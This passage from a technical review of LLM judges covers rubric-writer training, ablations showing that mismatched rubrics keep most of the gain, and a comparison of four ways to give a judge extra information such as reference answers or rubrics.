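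2. **Learn to answer.** The trained rubric writer produces a rubric for each training question. A second teacher sees this rubric and gives targets for an answer ŷ that the student writes from the question alone.

Both stages use the forward KL on the student's own text, as in Zhao and colleagues' method. The loss for the first stage is

L_rubric = E_(r ~ p_S(·|x)) Σ_t KL( p_T(· | x, y\*, r_<t) ‖ p_S(· | x, r_<t) )

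The loss for the second stage has the same form, with the rubric as the teacher's extra input.

The first stage lets developers produce rubrics for questions without a reference answer. To test whether that stage was necessary, Gu and colleagues trained the second stage with rubrics from other sources. The figures are averages over six tests of science and general reasoning, with Qwen3-8B as the student.

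| What the second teacher saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 65.9 |
| Reference answer, no rubric | 69.7 |
| Rubric from the untrained 8B model | 69.9 |
| Rubric from an untrained 14B model | 70.7 |
| Rubric from the trained writer | 70.6 |
| Trained writer's rubric for a different question | 70.0 |

Training the rubric writer added 0.7 points over prompting the 8B model for rubrics, and the trained writer did as well as a larger model. But using a rubric for the wrong question preserved 4.1 of the 4.7 points gained, so most of the improvement didn't depend on what the rubric contained, as in the mathematics experiments with shuffled solutions. Gu and colleagues suggest that the teacher uses the reference answer to correct bad rubrics, but by their description the second teacher doesn't see that answer.

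In one of their examples, a chemistry problem, the reference rubric gives the correct volume of acid, 133.04 cm³, while the predicted rubric only requires the response to calculate the volume accurately. A judge with the predicted rubric would still have to work out the volume.

Gu and colleagues did not try their rubrics on a judge. A developer could train a model to predict an annotator's reason from the prompt and the two answers, then show the prediction to the judge. The prediction can't contain anything about this particular annotator that the prompt and answers don't reveal. It could still lead the judge to check something it would otherwise skip, much as writing a rationale before the verdict does.

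*Do Before You Judge* (2025) tests a simple form of prediction, in which the judge answers the question itself and then uses that answer as the reference. Its verdicts improved on questions it had answered correctly and got worse on those it had answered wrongly. In the rice example, a judge that calculates 750 grams would catch B's mistake, while one that calculates 700 would mark the correct answer wrong.

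### Choosing between the four

None of these studies compares all four uses on the same cases, so the choice rests mainly on practical differences.

| Use of the information | What a judgement requires | Cost of a judgement | What a person can inspect | Effect of wrong text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distil it into the judge | The case | One run of the judge | A rationale, if the judge writes one | Repeated mistakes become habits |
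| Supply it at test time | The case and its summary | One run with a longer prompt, plus any work to produce the summary | The summary and the rationale | It can mislead one verdict, and someone can correct it |
| Use the informed judge only in training | Nothing, since the judge has finished its work | None in use, but many comparisons in training | Stored verdicts from training | The trained model earns reward for bad answers |
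| Predict it | The case and a model that writes the text | An extra piece of writing before each verdict | The predicted text and the rationale | A bad prediction can mislead the verdict, and similar cases may repeat it |

Supplying the text makes a judge easier to inspect because a person can see what the judge read. However, Lee and colleagues' results show that a judge may disregard the text. A distilled judge provides at most a rationale, which can look convincing even when the verdict is wrong, as in the speech study.

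Distillation is the better choice when new cases keep arriving without the extra information but contain enough clues for a student to learn from. If the verdict depends on a passage the judge can't see, the judge needs to be given that passage.

Supplying the text is better for a fixed set of test questions. An expert can write a reference answer once for each question, and the judge can use it for every model tested. An annotator's reason is harder to reuse because it usually concerns one particular pair of answers. Supplying the text also makes sense when the system being judged already has the relevant documents, or when somebody may challenge individual verdicts.

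An informed judge used only in training suits developers who want a better answering model and have references for their training questions. Having the judge predict a summary is worth the extra computation mainly when people want to read or edit the criteria before the judge applies them.

Developers can check whether distillation is worth trying before they train anything. They can run the untrained judge on the same held-out cases with no help, with one general guideline, and with a summary for each case. If the guideline brings the judge close to its accuracy with the summaries, adding the guideline to the prompt is enough. If only the summaries help, distillation would have to recover the difference in accuracy between the guideline run and the summary run.
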